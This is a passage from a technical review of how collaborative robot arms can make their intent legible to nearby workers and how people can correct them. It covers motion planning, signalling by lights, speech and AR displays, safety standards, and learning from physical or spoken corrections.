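All these calculations assume that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is. But an assembler sees it from one side, and the housing may hide it for part of the reach. A swing to the right is obvious from across the table but hard to see from the side, because much of the movement is towards or away from the viewer.

In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa correct for this by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's two-dimensional view and measuring the cost there. Seen from the side, the further of two bottles appears higher, so the optimiser exaggerates the path upwards instead of to the right. When something will hide the hand for part of the path, the optimiser exaggerates only the visible parts, since the observer learns nothing from a bend they can't see.

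In the online tests, both corrections made a moving dot significantly more legible. One cue backfired late in the movement, when the dot had to come down again to reach its goal. Several people wrote that the dot "appeared to be changing goals".

With a simulated robot arm, the correction raised the share of correct guesses from 20% to 44%, in 278 responses. If people were choosing between two bottles, as in the other scenes, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the robot's movement probably misled more people than it helped, even after the correction. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that changing the arm's path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the head and torso as well.

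To plan a movement for a particular viewpoint, the robot also has to know where the observer is. Two people on opposite sides of a bench might need different cues from the same movement. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni point out in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* that a legible movement is wasted if it happens outside the observer's field of view. An assembler bent over the housing will miss a carefully planned arc but might still hear a sound.

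### Straight paths and crowded benches

The early experiments used two goals on a nearly empty table. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues used a row of 15 cups, ten of which were possible targets. Thirty people watched a real Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, from close by. Each person saw 150 reaches, all lasting eight seconds, and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. The researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right cup.

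People recognised the target soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout, and next soonest when it pointed at the cup but followed an exaggerated curve. The difference was fairly consistent but not statistically significant in any pairwise comparison, so the curve appears to have given no benefit. On the same straight path, people were significantly slower to settle on the target when the hand pointed at the table instead of the cup. Early in the reach, the worst movement was the one that turned the joints as little as possible, which is efficient for the robot but looks odd to an observer.

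Zhao and colleagues suggest that the curve did not help because the row was crowded, and the observer model supports this explanation. If a third tray is added to the worked example at (0.4, 1), the target becomes the middle tray. Halfway along the straight path, the model assigns the target a probability of 43%. At the bend of the bowed path, that probability falls to 38% and the new tray becomes the most likely goal at 55%, because swinging away from one tray brings the hand closer to the direct route to another. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that when the goal was in the middle of a row, the most legible path was the direct one.

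The model can therefore explain the result, as long as its list of goals is complete. The planner in *Through the Clutter* instead adapts the path using a measure of how cluttered the scene is. In an in-person study with Baxter robots, its paths were significantly more legible than those of the existing method. So robots can still move legibly in crowded scenes, but a rule that always makes them swing wide is a poor choice there.

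#### Do people exaggerate?

People may not naturally exaggerate their movements to signal a target. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles 5 cm apart, both normally and in a way that made the target clear to someone watching, with half doing the normal reaches first. Most hardly exaggerated when trying to make the target clear. Their reaches took slightly longer, 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and they opened their hand earlier and often changed how they took hold of the bottle. Noticeable swings appeared only in a few cases where one bottle was partly in the way of the other.

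The team then gave these cues to a simulated arm and showed 96 videos to 30 people, who stopped each one when they thought they knew the target. The score was the share of the video that had played by then, with a wrong answer counting as 1, so lower is better. The average was 0.53 with no cues. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.63. A slower reach combined with a more telling grasp lowered it to 0.46, and all four cues together lowered it to 0.44.

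Slow movement may have scored better partly because reaction time takes up a smaller share of a longer video. Exaggeration may also work better than its poor result suggests. Kebüde and colleagues note that participants watched on a flat screen from one angle, which is the problem Nikolaidis's method tries to solve. They also cite a 2016 comparison by Bodden and colleagues, in which no style of movement was best overall and direct paths could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

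The evidence that a robot's hand can show its intent is more consistent than the evidence that its path can. Pointing the gripper at the right tray from the start requires no detour, and it worked in a crowded scene with a real robot. For most benches, this looks like the better thing to try first, with a bowed path kept for when two targets are close together and the assembler has a good view.

Exaggeration can also take the robot's arm into space that someone else is using. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to one of their examples, the legible path passed much closer to it than the predictable path did. If the obstacle is the assembler's forearm, the distance and contact limits have to take priority, and a safety filter that changes the path may remove the cue to the robot's intent.

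### Getting used to a robot

Most of these experiments measured how newcomers read a robot's movement. An assembler who sees the same arm make the same reach 400 times a day will soon learn to predict it, whatever path the arm takes. In the tea experiment, one participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each time and so hardly had to wait for the robot, even though it was using functional motion.

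In the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan examines whether a robot can train people's expectations, a process Dragan calls familiarization. Dragan and Srinivasa describe early results in which seeing more examples helped people anticipate smooth, direct movements, but helped much less when the robot followed a less natural rule. In Zhao's experiment, people also got faster over the three blocks of 50 reaches. They improved most on the awkward joint-saving movement, but were still slower on it than on the others.

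Practice can therefore make up for some of a movement's lack of clarity, but probably not all of it. After the first few hours with a scripted robot that repeats one job, consistent movement is likely to matter more than exaggerated movement. This is an inference, because none of these experiments followed workers for days or weeks. Consistency helps less when the order of the steps keeps changing, because a worker who knows each reach well still has to work out which one the robot has begun.

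Learned policies make it harder for people to predict a robot's movements from familiarity. A robot trained on varied demonstrations may reach for the same tray by a different route each time, so the assembler has less of a pattern to learn.

### Legible motion in learned policies

An engineer can plan a legible path for a scripted robot in advance. With a learned policy, the engineer has to build a preference for legible motion into the model or into how it generates movements. The recent work does this with diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts with a sequence of random numbers. A trained network estimates the noise in the sequence, the software removes some of it, and repeating this many times produces a usable sequence of movements.

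Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), steer this process away from the goal that the observer might confuse with the real one. At every step, the network makes three estimates of the noise: one for the target, one for the other goal and one with no goal given. The software then combines them:

**e = (1 + w) e_target − α w e_other − (1 − α) w e_none**

Here w sets the strength of the steering, and α sets how much of it is directed away from the other goal. The best values of α were close to 1. When α is 1, the formula becomes e_target + w (e_target − e_other), so the software amplifies the difference between a reach for one tray and a reach for the other. This requires no extra training, but the demonstrations must include some clear reaches for the policy to imitate.

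The steering weakens as the movement goes on because early clarity matters most to an observer. Bronars and colleagues also found that strong steering throughout could push the robot into situations unlike its training data, from which it often failed to recover. On a real Franka arm reaching for one of two blocks, the steering raised the legibility score from 0.42 to 0.68 while the success rate stayed at 97%. In simulation, the steered policy used a single style of reach, while the ordinary policy reproduced the full variety of its demonstrations. This consistency might help people learn how the robot moves, but the study did not test this with human observers.

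The legibility score in that test was computed from how far the hand stays from the other block, especially early in the movement, so steering away from that block is almost certain to raise it. Kebüde's exaggerated reaches also moved away from the wrong bottle, but people guessed less accurately. A better score therefore can't replace a test with observers.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) adds an adjustable legibility setting, from −1 for deliberately ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model generates a path at the chosen setting, and a second turns it into robot movements. At the highest setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser on computed scores. The path at 0 may not be the one people would expect, because the training software ranks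 example paths by legibility and assigns 0 to the one in the middle. The system was tested only in simulation, without human participants.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) describe the newest of the three systems in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. It switches between legible motion, which can require a detour, and the shortest path. The system draws an ellipse around the space between the robot's hand and its target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, a small added network steers the policy towards legible motion. Otherwise, a second network steers it towards the shortest path. The researchers trained the first network on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the second on the most efficient fifth, leaving the original policy unchanged.

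They scored the results with a formula that rewards distance from the other goal when the goals are close together, and short paths when they are far apart. For reaching towards blocks in simulation, the scores were:

| Policy | Ambiguous scenes | Clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Switching policy | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The switching policy loses a little clarity in ambiguous scenes but avoids a lot of needless exaggeration elsewhere. The tea experiment offers some evidence from people that switching makes sense, since legible motion helped there only when the cups were close together. But a robot that sometimes reaches directly and sometimes in an arc may be harder to get used to, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They ran the system on a real Franka arm, where it took about five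 seconds on average to compute a movement, roughly the same as the unmodified policy. An assembler who had to wait that long before each reach would lose far more time than a clearer path could save.

All three systems also need a list of the goals the observer might have in mind. In the experiments, the software received the positions of the target and one alternative. On a real bench, the alternatives include the trays, the screwdriver rack, the housing and the assembler's outstretched hand, and they change from one step to the next. A vision-language-action model outputs movements without any such list, so another part of the system would have to supply it.

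## When do lights, displays and speech help?

A robot can use lights, displays or speech to show where it is going, instead of relying on the shape of its path. It could light a lamp beside the right-hand tray, project its path onto the bench or play the words "fetching a long screw". Explicit signals like these suit an arm with no face, but they take up the person's attention or need extra equipment, and the arm may not do what it signalled.

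### What signals tell people

Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 separate signals in them. Some only drew attention to the robot or asked the person for help. At a bench, four kinds of information matter:

- Whether the robot has detected the person or object in front of it. A projector might outline everything the sensors have found, for instance. Only 12 of the 172 signals were of this kind.
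- What state the robot is in, such as moving or stopped. Another 27 signals conveyed this, for example with a coloured strip of LEDs.
- Where the robot will move or what it will pick up. This was by far the largest group, with 93 signals.
- Why it is moving, for example to clear space for the last screw. The review has no category for reasons.

Surprisingly few signals showed whether the robot had detected a person, though an assembler about to reach under the arm would probably want that information most. A lamp could come on whenever the sensors register a hand. It would have to go out promptly when they lose track of the hand, because someone who trusts a lamp that has stayed on too long may be in more danger than someone who just watches the arm.

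Most of this research is about robots that drive or fly. Only 13 of the 77 papers used a robotic arm, and people shared a task with the robot in only 18. Results from corridors and warehouses may not apply to work at a bench, where people's hands and eyes are already busy.

### Lights, speech and text

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on one robot, the four-legged Spot. The 210 participants watched online videos of the robot at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move, and predicted what it would do next. With no signal, they were correct about 14% of the time. Body movements such as leaning or crouching raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%.

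The test partly favoured words, because the text read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos to make it visible, and they hadn't optimised the body movements for legibility. Random guessing among the six answers would have been right about 17% of the time, so the videos without a signal gave people almost no information. An assembler who can see an arm halfway to a tray has much more. The study is good evidence that words are clearer than lights, but it probably overstates how much either would help at a bench.

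Adding a second matching signal did not make people more accurate than a single explicit one. It did make them slightly more confident.

Even a signal that people understand may not prevent collisions. Pascher and colleagues describe an experiment by Aubert and colleagues in which a person and a humanoid robot took items from the same bins, while small displays showed which bin the robot would reach into next. The displays did not significantly reduce the number of physical conflicts. Combining a display with a movement cue communicated the robot's destination better than either alone.

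The position of a light also matters. LeMasurier and colleagues compared lights and small movements as warnings that a humanoid at an assembly station was about to move. People rated an LED bracelet on the robot, close to the shared workspace, as the most noticeable and least confusing signal. A slight side-to-side movement of the robot's hand also received fairly high ratings. The bracelet is cheap, and the assembler can see it without looking up from the job. But it warns only that the arm will move, so it would not help anyone choose between the two trays.

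People have to learn what each colour or pattern of light means, so lights seem best suited to a few fixed messages, such as "about to move" or "gripper about to open". Most participants in the handover study by Scheidemann and colleagues were unsure when the robot would let go, which a light beside the gripper could signal.

### Showing the planned path

An augmented-reality headset can draw a robot arm's future positions over the wearer's view of the bench. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 32 people and a Baxter robot. For each of 14 movements, participants judged whether the arm would hit blocks on a table. They did this by watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, by viewing the planned path on a monitor, and by viewing it through a Microsoft HoloLens headset.

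| Result | Watching the arm | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Average time per judgement | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| Participants who preferred it | 0 | 2 | 30 |

The headset was significantly more accurate than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than just watching. Rosen and colleagues report that the headset reduced time by 62% compared with the monitor, but their averages give a reduction of 38%.

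The gain over watching the arm is harder to interpret because everyone watched the arm first and then judged the same 14 movements again with the other methods, so practice may explain some of it. With the headset, the real arm also stayed still while people walked around and inspected the path. An assembler mid-job can't spend 12 seconds inspecting each reach. Even with the headset, people misjudged nearly a quarter of the movements.

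The HoloLens also had drawbacks. It could draw graphics in only a small part of the wearer's view, and it drew the virtual arm in front of real objects that should have hidden it. Some participants said that the image didn't always line up with the robot, or that setup took a long time. A headset seems more useful to an engineer checking a new program before its first run than to someone who repeats the same handover all day. The experiment tested something close to the engineer's task.

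Other headset studies also found benefits from showing the path, although they measured different things. Walker and colleagues displayed a flying robot's intended path and direction. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) reports that this made people more efficient than seeing only which way the robot was facing. Tsamis and colleagues drew a robot arm's path as a line of small spheres. Pascher and colleagues report that people completed the task more efficiently with this display, with less idle time for the robot and fewer interruptions.

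A projector can put the same information on a surface, so several people can see it without wearing a device. In a study by Chadalavada and colleagues, a robotic forklift projected its path onto the floor. People could then choose safer routes and come closer to the forklift without triggering a safety stop. Hetherington and colleagues found that people understood a projected arrow better than flashing lights.

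At a bench, however, the arm and the housing would block some of the projector's light, often where the assembler is working. Rosen and colleagues add that projection needs controlled lighting and that a special-purpose installation takes time and money to build. A small lamp on each of two trays would distinguish them about as well.

People can feel a vibration without looking away from their work. Che and colleagues gave people a wristband that vibrated when a mobile robot was moving to avoid them. Pascher and colleagues report that the wristband conveyed the robot's intent better than legible motion alone, reduced users' effort and increased trust. A wristband could warn an assembler who is looking at the housing, if it vibrates rarely enough that the assembler still treats each vibration as a warning.

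### Speech during physical contact

Speech can convey more than a lamp, including how hard the robot will press and what the person should do. Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), in *CoRI*, built a system that writes such sentences from the robot's planned path. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force begins or ends, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds.
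2. It draws each part of the path on a camera image of the scene, using colours for speed and force.
3. A vision-language model describes the drawing and infers the robot's purpose.
4. A second language model writes one plain sentence for each part, which the robot speaks.

In a test with sixteen people, one robot wiped each person's arm with a dry cloth and moved a mock razor over it, and another robot fed them. People rated their understanding of the robot higher with these sentences than with silence or with a fixed script of the form "I'm moving towards your elbow". The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers didn't test whether people could predict the movements better.

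Wang and colleagues also checked the sentences against full descriptions of what the planner intended. A language model estimated the probability that the sentences contained only information supported by those descriptions. The estimate averaged 95% for the generated sentences and ranged from 69% to 88% across tasks for the fixed script. So a robot can describe its plan accurately when that plan is complete.

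Talking takes time, though. After the opening sentence, the system starts each movement halfway through the sentence describing it, so a four-second sentence has to begin two seconds before the movement. That is fine for a slow wash, but a sentence before every reach for a screw would be tiresome, and factory noise could drown it out. It seems better to save speech for departures from the routine.

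### When announcements don't match movements

A learned policy often plans only about a second ahead. If a spoken sentence has to begin two seconds before the movement it describes, the policy will not yet have chosen that movement. Wang and colleagues say their system does not support such policies, partly because its language models respond too slowly.

The robot could instead announce its current step in words, such as "picking up the long screws". Some vision-language-action models already write a step like this before they compute movements. But a correct sentence doesn't guarantee a correct movement. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a plan to pick up a tin of soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the movements. Reading those plans aloud would not have warned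 anyone that the arm was getting the task wrong.

Wu and colleagues address the mismatch while the robot is running. Their software generates several possible movement sequences, simulates the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model pick the one that best fits the written plan. This raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined known skills in new ways. The method depends on predicting well what each movement will do. At a bench, that would include predicting how the assembler's hands will move, which is much harder than predicting how an object such as a tin of soup will move.

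Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, move the checking into training. Their model produces a written description of the intended movement and the point in the camera image where the gripper should end up. During this stage of training, the software generates several movements for each description. It scores each movement by comparing its change in position, rotation and gripper setting with the description, and by checking the gripper's location in a predicted image of the result. A small added network then learns to favour the movements that score well. When the robot is working, it needs to generate only one movement, which avoids the delay of simulating several.

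Zhang and colleagues report that movements matched their descriptions more closely and more tasks succeeded, both in simulation and on real robots. Their scores measure where a movement ends, so an arm could match its description and still take an unexpected route. The predicted image also comes from the model being trained, so an error in it could reward the wrong movement.

An announcement can also be accurate but too vague to help. "Approaching the bench", for example, would be true of nearly everything the arm does at the bench. Before training, the text from a model in *RoboAlign* (2026) mostly described broad steps, such as approaching a cloth. After training, it included details such as lining up the gripper.

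These projects use the text mainly to make the robot better at its task. A person relying on the text needs to know how often it is wrong, especially when the robot is about to fail. People may not become wary on their own. When Cohen and colleagues showed people contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body leaned left, they were no less confident than when they saw no signal.

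It therefore seems safest to generate each signal from the part of the system that controls the action being signaled. The command that opens the gripper could also switch on the release light. A direction light could use the movements the controller has already queued. At 0.32 m/s, the arm covers 32 cm in one second of queued movement. One second is short notice, but it is often enough for someone to move a hand. If the policy can replace queued movements before the arm carries them out, the light must change with them.

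### What the standards require

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required a robot designed for collaborative operation to show visibly when it was in that state. The 2025 revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, no longer uses the term "collaborative operation", so the old wording cannot have carried over unchanged. The new edition has a clause on status indication and warning devices, and another on signals in the information for users, but their titles don't show whether a light for collaborative work is still compulsory. A builder should check the full clauses before leaving the light out.

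Hartmann and colleagues found that the number of symbols in an informative annex grew from two to seven. The symbols now show people the robot's current state, such as power off, emergency stop or external control. Their comparison includes no requirement for a robot to announce its next movement, so an arm could apparently meet the standard without showing an assembler which tray it is heading for.

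Humanoids can also signal with their eyes, posture and hands, and the HRI4Humanoids working group has begun to develop standards for this. Its survey for experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, lists seven areas: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing. The group wants to agree on terms and technical specifications for each. It is still collecting evidence, including on whether experts accept ISO's definition of a humanoid.

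## How can a person correct a robot during a task?

When an assembler sees a robot arm heading for the wrong tray, the most natural way to redirect it is to push it. The effect of the push depends on the controller. A stiff position controller treats the push as a disturbance and drives the motors harder to stay on the planned path. A compliant controller gives way, then returns to the planned path once the person lets go. Other controllers use the push as evidence of what the person wants and change the rest of the movement accordingly.

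### Yielding to a push

The usual way to make an arm give way is impedance control. The motors make the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the planned path:

**F = K (x_planned − x) + B (v_planned − v)**

Here x and v are the arm's position and speed, K is the stiffness of the spring, B is the strength of the damper, and F is the force that pulls the arm back. If the stiffness is 200 N/m, an assembler has to keep pushing with 20 N to hold the arm 10 cm off its path. Hand guiding removes the spring, so the arm moves like a mass in a thick liquid and stays wherever the person leaves it.

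Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe impedance control as the most common approach to physical interaction. With this approach, the robot resumes its original plan after every push, so a person who dislikes the plan has to keep pushing until the task is over.

An arm with more joints than its task needs can shift its elbow while its hand stays still, as a person can with a palm flat on a table. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that uses this freedom. If someone deliberately pushes the robot's hand, the controller treats the push as a request to change the task and lets them guide the hand. If they push another part of the arm, that part yields while the hand carries on with the task. The assembler could therefore push the elbow away from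 the last screw hole without disturbing the housing in the gripper, and the robot wouldn't need a new plan. The controller needs a camera or extra sensors to locate the push.

### Treating a push as evidence

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), proposed a way for a robot to learn from a push while the task is still under way. In their example, a robot carries a coffee mug too high above a table. Its planner measures several features of each possible path, such as its length and the mug's height and tilt. Each feature has a weight, and the planner picks the path with the lowest weighted total, or cost. When somebody pushes the arm, the software does the following:

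1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. Nearby points on the path move too, while the start and the end stay fixed. The result is an estimate of the path the person wants.
2. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights, which the arm follows under impedance control.

The adjustment in the second step is:

**θ_new = θ − α (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))**

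Φ stands for the features of a path, θ for their weights, and α for how much the robot learns from one push. Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign because their weights measure reward instead of cost, but the two forms are equivalent.

Suppose the robot carries a cup at an average height of 0.5 m and gives height a weight of 0. A push lowers the path to 0.3 m. With α = 5, the new weight on height is 0 − 5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 1, so height now adds to the cost and the planner looks for a lower path.

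The software looks for weights that give the corrected path a much lower score than the planned one, where lower is better, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights. It maximises θ · (Φ(planned path) − Φ(corrected path)) − |θ − θ_old|² / 2α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. A larger α weakens the penalty, so the weights move further.

The right α depends on the other costs. Suppose that lowering the cup's path by d metres adds 2.5 d² to the cost because the movement is less efficient. With a weight of θ on height, the cheapest path is then θ / 5 metres lower than the original. A weight of 1 lowers it by 0.2 m, to where the person pushed it. With α = 10, the weight would rise to 2 and the arm would drop to 0.1 m. If the person then lifted it back to 0.3 m, the weight would return to zero and the arm to 0.5 m, and this could repeat indefinitely. With α = 2.5,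 the arm would settle at 0.4 m after one push and 0.35 m after two. Learning too slowly is probably better than learning too fast, because the assembler only has to push a few more times.

Changing the weights also affects parts of the task that the person hasn't corrected. If the cup later passes over a second table, the robot will carry it low there too. Losey and colleagues compared this with a method that bends the path without changing the weights. In their simulation of a robot carrying coffee over a laptop, the simulated person needed more corrections and more effort when the robot only bent its path.

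### Tests with people

Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a Kinova JACO2 arm. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and made one mistake. It tilted the cup, held it too high or passed it over a laptop. Participants corrected the arm by hand, attempting each task twice with the learning method and twice with impedance control alone. With the learning method, they pushed for significantly less time and with less total effort, and the arm came closer to the path the researchers wanted.

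They also answered questions on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

| Participants' rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood the task | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Correcting it took little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The result in the first row was partly guaranteed, because one of its questions was whether the robot had learned from corrections, and only one version could learn. The last row matters more for safety. Learning did not make the arm significantly more or less predictable, and one participant said a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". An assembler who expects the arm to spring back may be surprised when it takes a new route.

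The tasks were also easier than correcting a robot in practice, because the researchers showed participants the path to teach and the software had only one weight to learn, which was always the right one.

### Misread corrections

#### One push, several changes

It is hard to push a jointed arm and change only one aspect of its motion. Someone who presses the cup down towards the table will probably tilt it as well. Suppose the weight on tilt starts at 1, and the push that lowers the cup by 0.2 m also raises its tilt score by 0.1. With α = 5, the weight on tilt falls to 0.5, so the robot treats spilling as half as serious as before, and the person has to correct that too.

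Losey and colleagues address this problem by scaling the features so that their changes are comparable, then updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In this example, height changed most, so the weight on tilt stays at 1. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this method cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught the arm with both rules. When height and tilt both needed correcting, the one-feature rule produced more accurate weights. When only height was wrong, it limited unintended changes to the weight on tilt but learned the weight on height less accurately than the ordinary rule did. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule ignored what they showed about height. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between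 the rules, but participants reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned when they used the one-feature rule.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. Sometimes a person needs two pushes to make one correction, for example one to lower the cup and another to straighten it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) develops a method that interprets such pushes together.

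#### The missing feature

The person may also care about something that isn't on the robot's list. An assembler might push the arm away because it blocks the light. If the software tracks only path length, height and tilt, the ordinary rule will still change the weight on one of these features, because almost any push alters them a little.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for wasted effort as a sign of this. Their software calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

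**β = k / (2λ (|u|² − |u*|²))**

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. A high β means the known features explain the push well.

Suppose height is the only known feature and the assembler pushes with 10 N. If 9.8 N of this points downwards, a push of 9.8 N straight down would have had the same effect on height, and the squared forces of the two pushes differ by about 4. If only 3 N points downwards, the difference is 91, so β is about 23 times lower and the assembler was probably trying to do something other than lower the cup.

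The software converts β into a probability that the known features explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the update by roughly that probability. If that probability is 10%, the push in the cup example would raise the weight on height by about 0.1 instead of 1.

In a study with 12 people, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. That makes sense, since learning less from a confusing push doesn't help the robot work out what the person wanted. To find out, the robot could ask, or let the person demonstrate the missing feature.

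The method can also miss the problem. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their body, some of the paths also avoided a laptop. The software's features included the laptop but not the body, so it wrongly attributed those paths to the laptop with high confidence. A longer list of features makes this error more likely, because with enough of them the software can explain almost any push.

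When this software replans, it keeps the total duration of the movement fixed, so a correction that lengthens the path makes the arm move faster and can push it past its contact speed limit. At the bench, an arm already moving at its limit of 0.32 m/s would speed up to about 0.35 m/s if its path became 10% longer. The planner should allow more time for longer paths.

#### Corrections and accidental bumps

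Some contacts aren't corrections. If an assembler backs into the robot's arm while reaching for a cloth, the robot should not treat the bump as a request to carry the cup lower.

Lippi and colleagues use two neural networks to distinguish deliberate from accidental contact with a robot arm. The first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the contact by how the strength of the force changes over time. The arm yields to deliberate contact and moves away after accidental contact. Before the networks run, the software subtracts the forces that the task itself should produce, which it estimates from a few runs with nobody touching the robot. Otherwise, pressing a part into a housing could look like a push from a person.

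The training data came from people touching a moving arm on purpose and by accident. Real accidents are hard to collect in a laboratory, and someone who bumps into a robot for a dataset may move differently from someone who didn't know it was there.

A robot could also reserve particular gestures for corrections, so that a grab means "follow me" and a tap means "carry on". *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) cites an experiment by Bianchini and colleagues in which a network sorted touches on a UR5e cobot into taps, touches, grabs and slips. The network was right 81% of the time, which is too unreliable for anything that depends on a single gesture.

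The robot can yield to a contact at once, before classifying it, because giving way to a bump usually does little harm. It can wait to change its weights until the push has lasted long enough to look deliberate. If the push is still ambiguous, the robot can leave its weights unchanged.

### Correcting a robot by voice

Pushing a robot's arm is a good way to show where it should go, but speech is better for asking for a different size of screw, and it leaves the person's hands free.

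In an early system, *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), people steered a Franka arm with a two-axis joystick while talking to it. The model converted the two joystick values into a movement with six components, three for position and three for rotation, and the person's words determined the conversion. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", the joystick moved the robot's hand towards the book and then the shelf. If the book reached the shelf at the wrong angle, the person could say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick would then control the tilt.

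This arrangement needed only 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, because the person did much of each task. It also meant that a misunderstood phrase changed what the joystick did but didn't by itself make the arm move. In a study with 12 people, the system completed more tasks than a fully autonomous policy or a joystick system that took only one instruction.

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) let people correct a robot by speaking instead of using a joystick. One policy chose short instructions and another turned them into movements. A spoken correction replaced the first policy's instruction, and the system later used the corrections to retrain that policy. On three long two-armed tasks, the retrained policy had a 20% higher success rate than the original, with no new training signal except the spoken corrections. With live corrections from a person, the robot did only slightly better than with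 the retrained policy alone, and good instructions didn't help when the second policy couldn't carry them out.

Physical Intelligence used a similar division in *Hi Robot* (2025). A vision-language model processes the request and the camera images and sends short commands to a vision-language-action model, which moves the arms. People could change a request partway through, for example by saying "leave the rest" while the robot was clearing a table, and the commands changed accordingly. A single vision-language-action model without the upper level did not react to such interruptions, although it also accepted language as input. To be interruptible, a robot therefore needs some part of its system to process new instructions during the task and revise the current step.

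More recent systems accept other kinds of input during a task. *RoboPrompt* (2026) describes one, Steerable Policies, in which the software translates users' varied prompts into language for the policy.

Speech is slow compared with a moving arm. "No, the long screws" takes about a second to say, and an arm moving at 0.32 m/s travels 32 cm in that time, before the software has processed a word. "To the right" is also ambiguous when the person and the robot face each other across a bench. It seems best to redirect the current motion by hand and use speech to change what the robot does next. An urgent "stop" needs to reach the robot by a more dependable route than a language model.

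### When a person pushes a learned policy

The update rule for the cup needs a list of weighted features, which a learned policy doesn't have. After a push, the policy computes its next movements from the arm's new position. It may continue sensibly or head straight back to its usual route. It may also get stuck because its training data contained nothing similar, as Bronars and colleagues found with strong steering.

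#### Steering without retraining

Run-time steering changes a policy's output without changing its parameters. A diffusion policy removes noise in many steps, so the software has many chances to intervene. RoboPrompt describes an earlier method, Inference-Time Policy Steering, as using visual guidance to bias this process towards what the person wants.

RoboPrompt first turns a small amount of human input into a rough draft of the movement. The policy then refines the draft, starting from an adjustable point in the noise-removal process. The earlier it starts, the more it can change the draft, which lets it correct the person's mistakes but also override what they asked for. The best setting probably varies with the task. An assembler pushing the arm off a trapped cable wants the robot to obey, while one vaguely indicating a tray would welcome help with the grasp.

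Other policies produce movements as a series of codes, each depending on the ones before it. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts codes derived from the user's input into the series and lets the policy complete the rest, without retraining. For example, a push to the left could fix the code for sideways movement, and the policy would then generate a rotation and gripper setting to go with it.

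#### Training on corrections

A person has to steer the policy again each time it repeats a mistake. To remove the mistake, engineers can add corrections to the training data, an approach known as DAgger (dataset aggregation). A policy trained only on good demonstrations may not have learned to recover from its own errors. Corrections add examples of how to recover in the situations those errors lead to.

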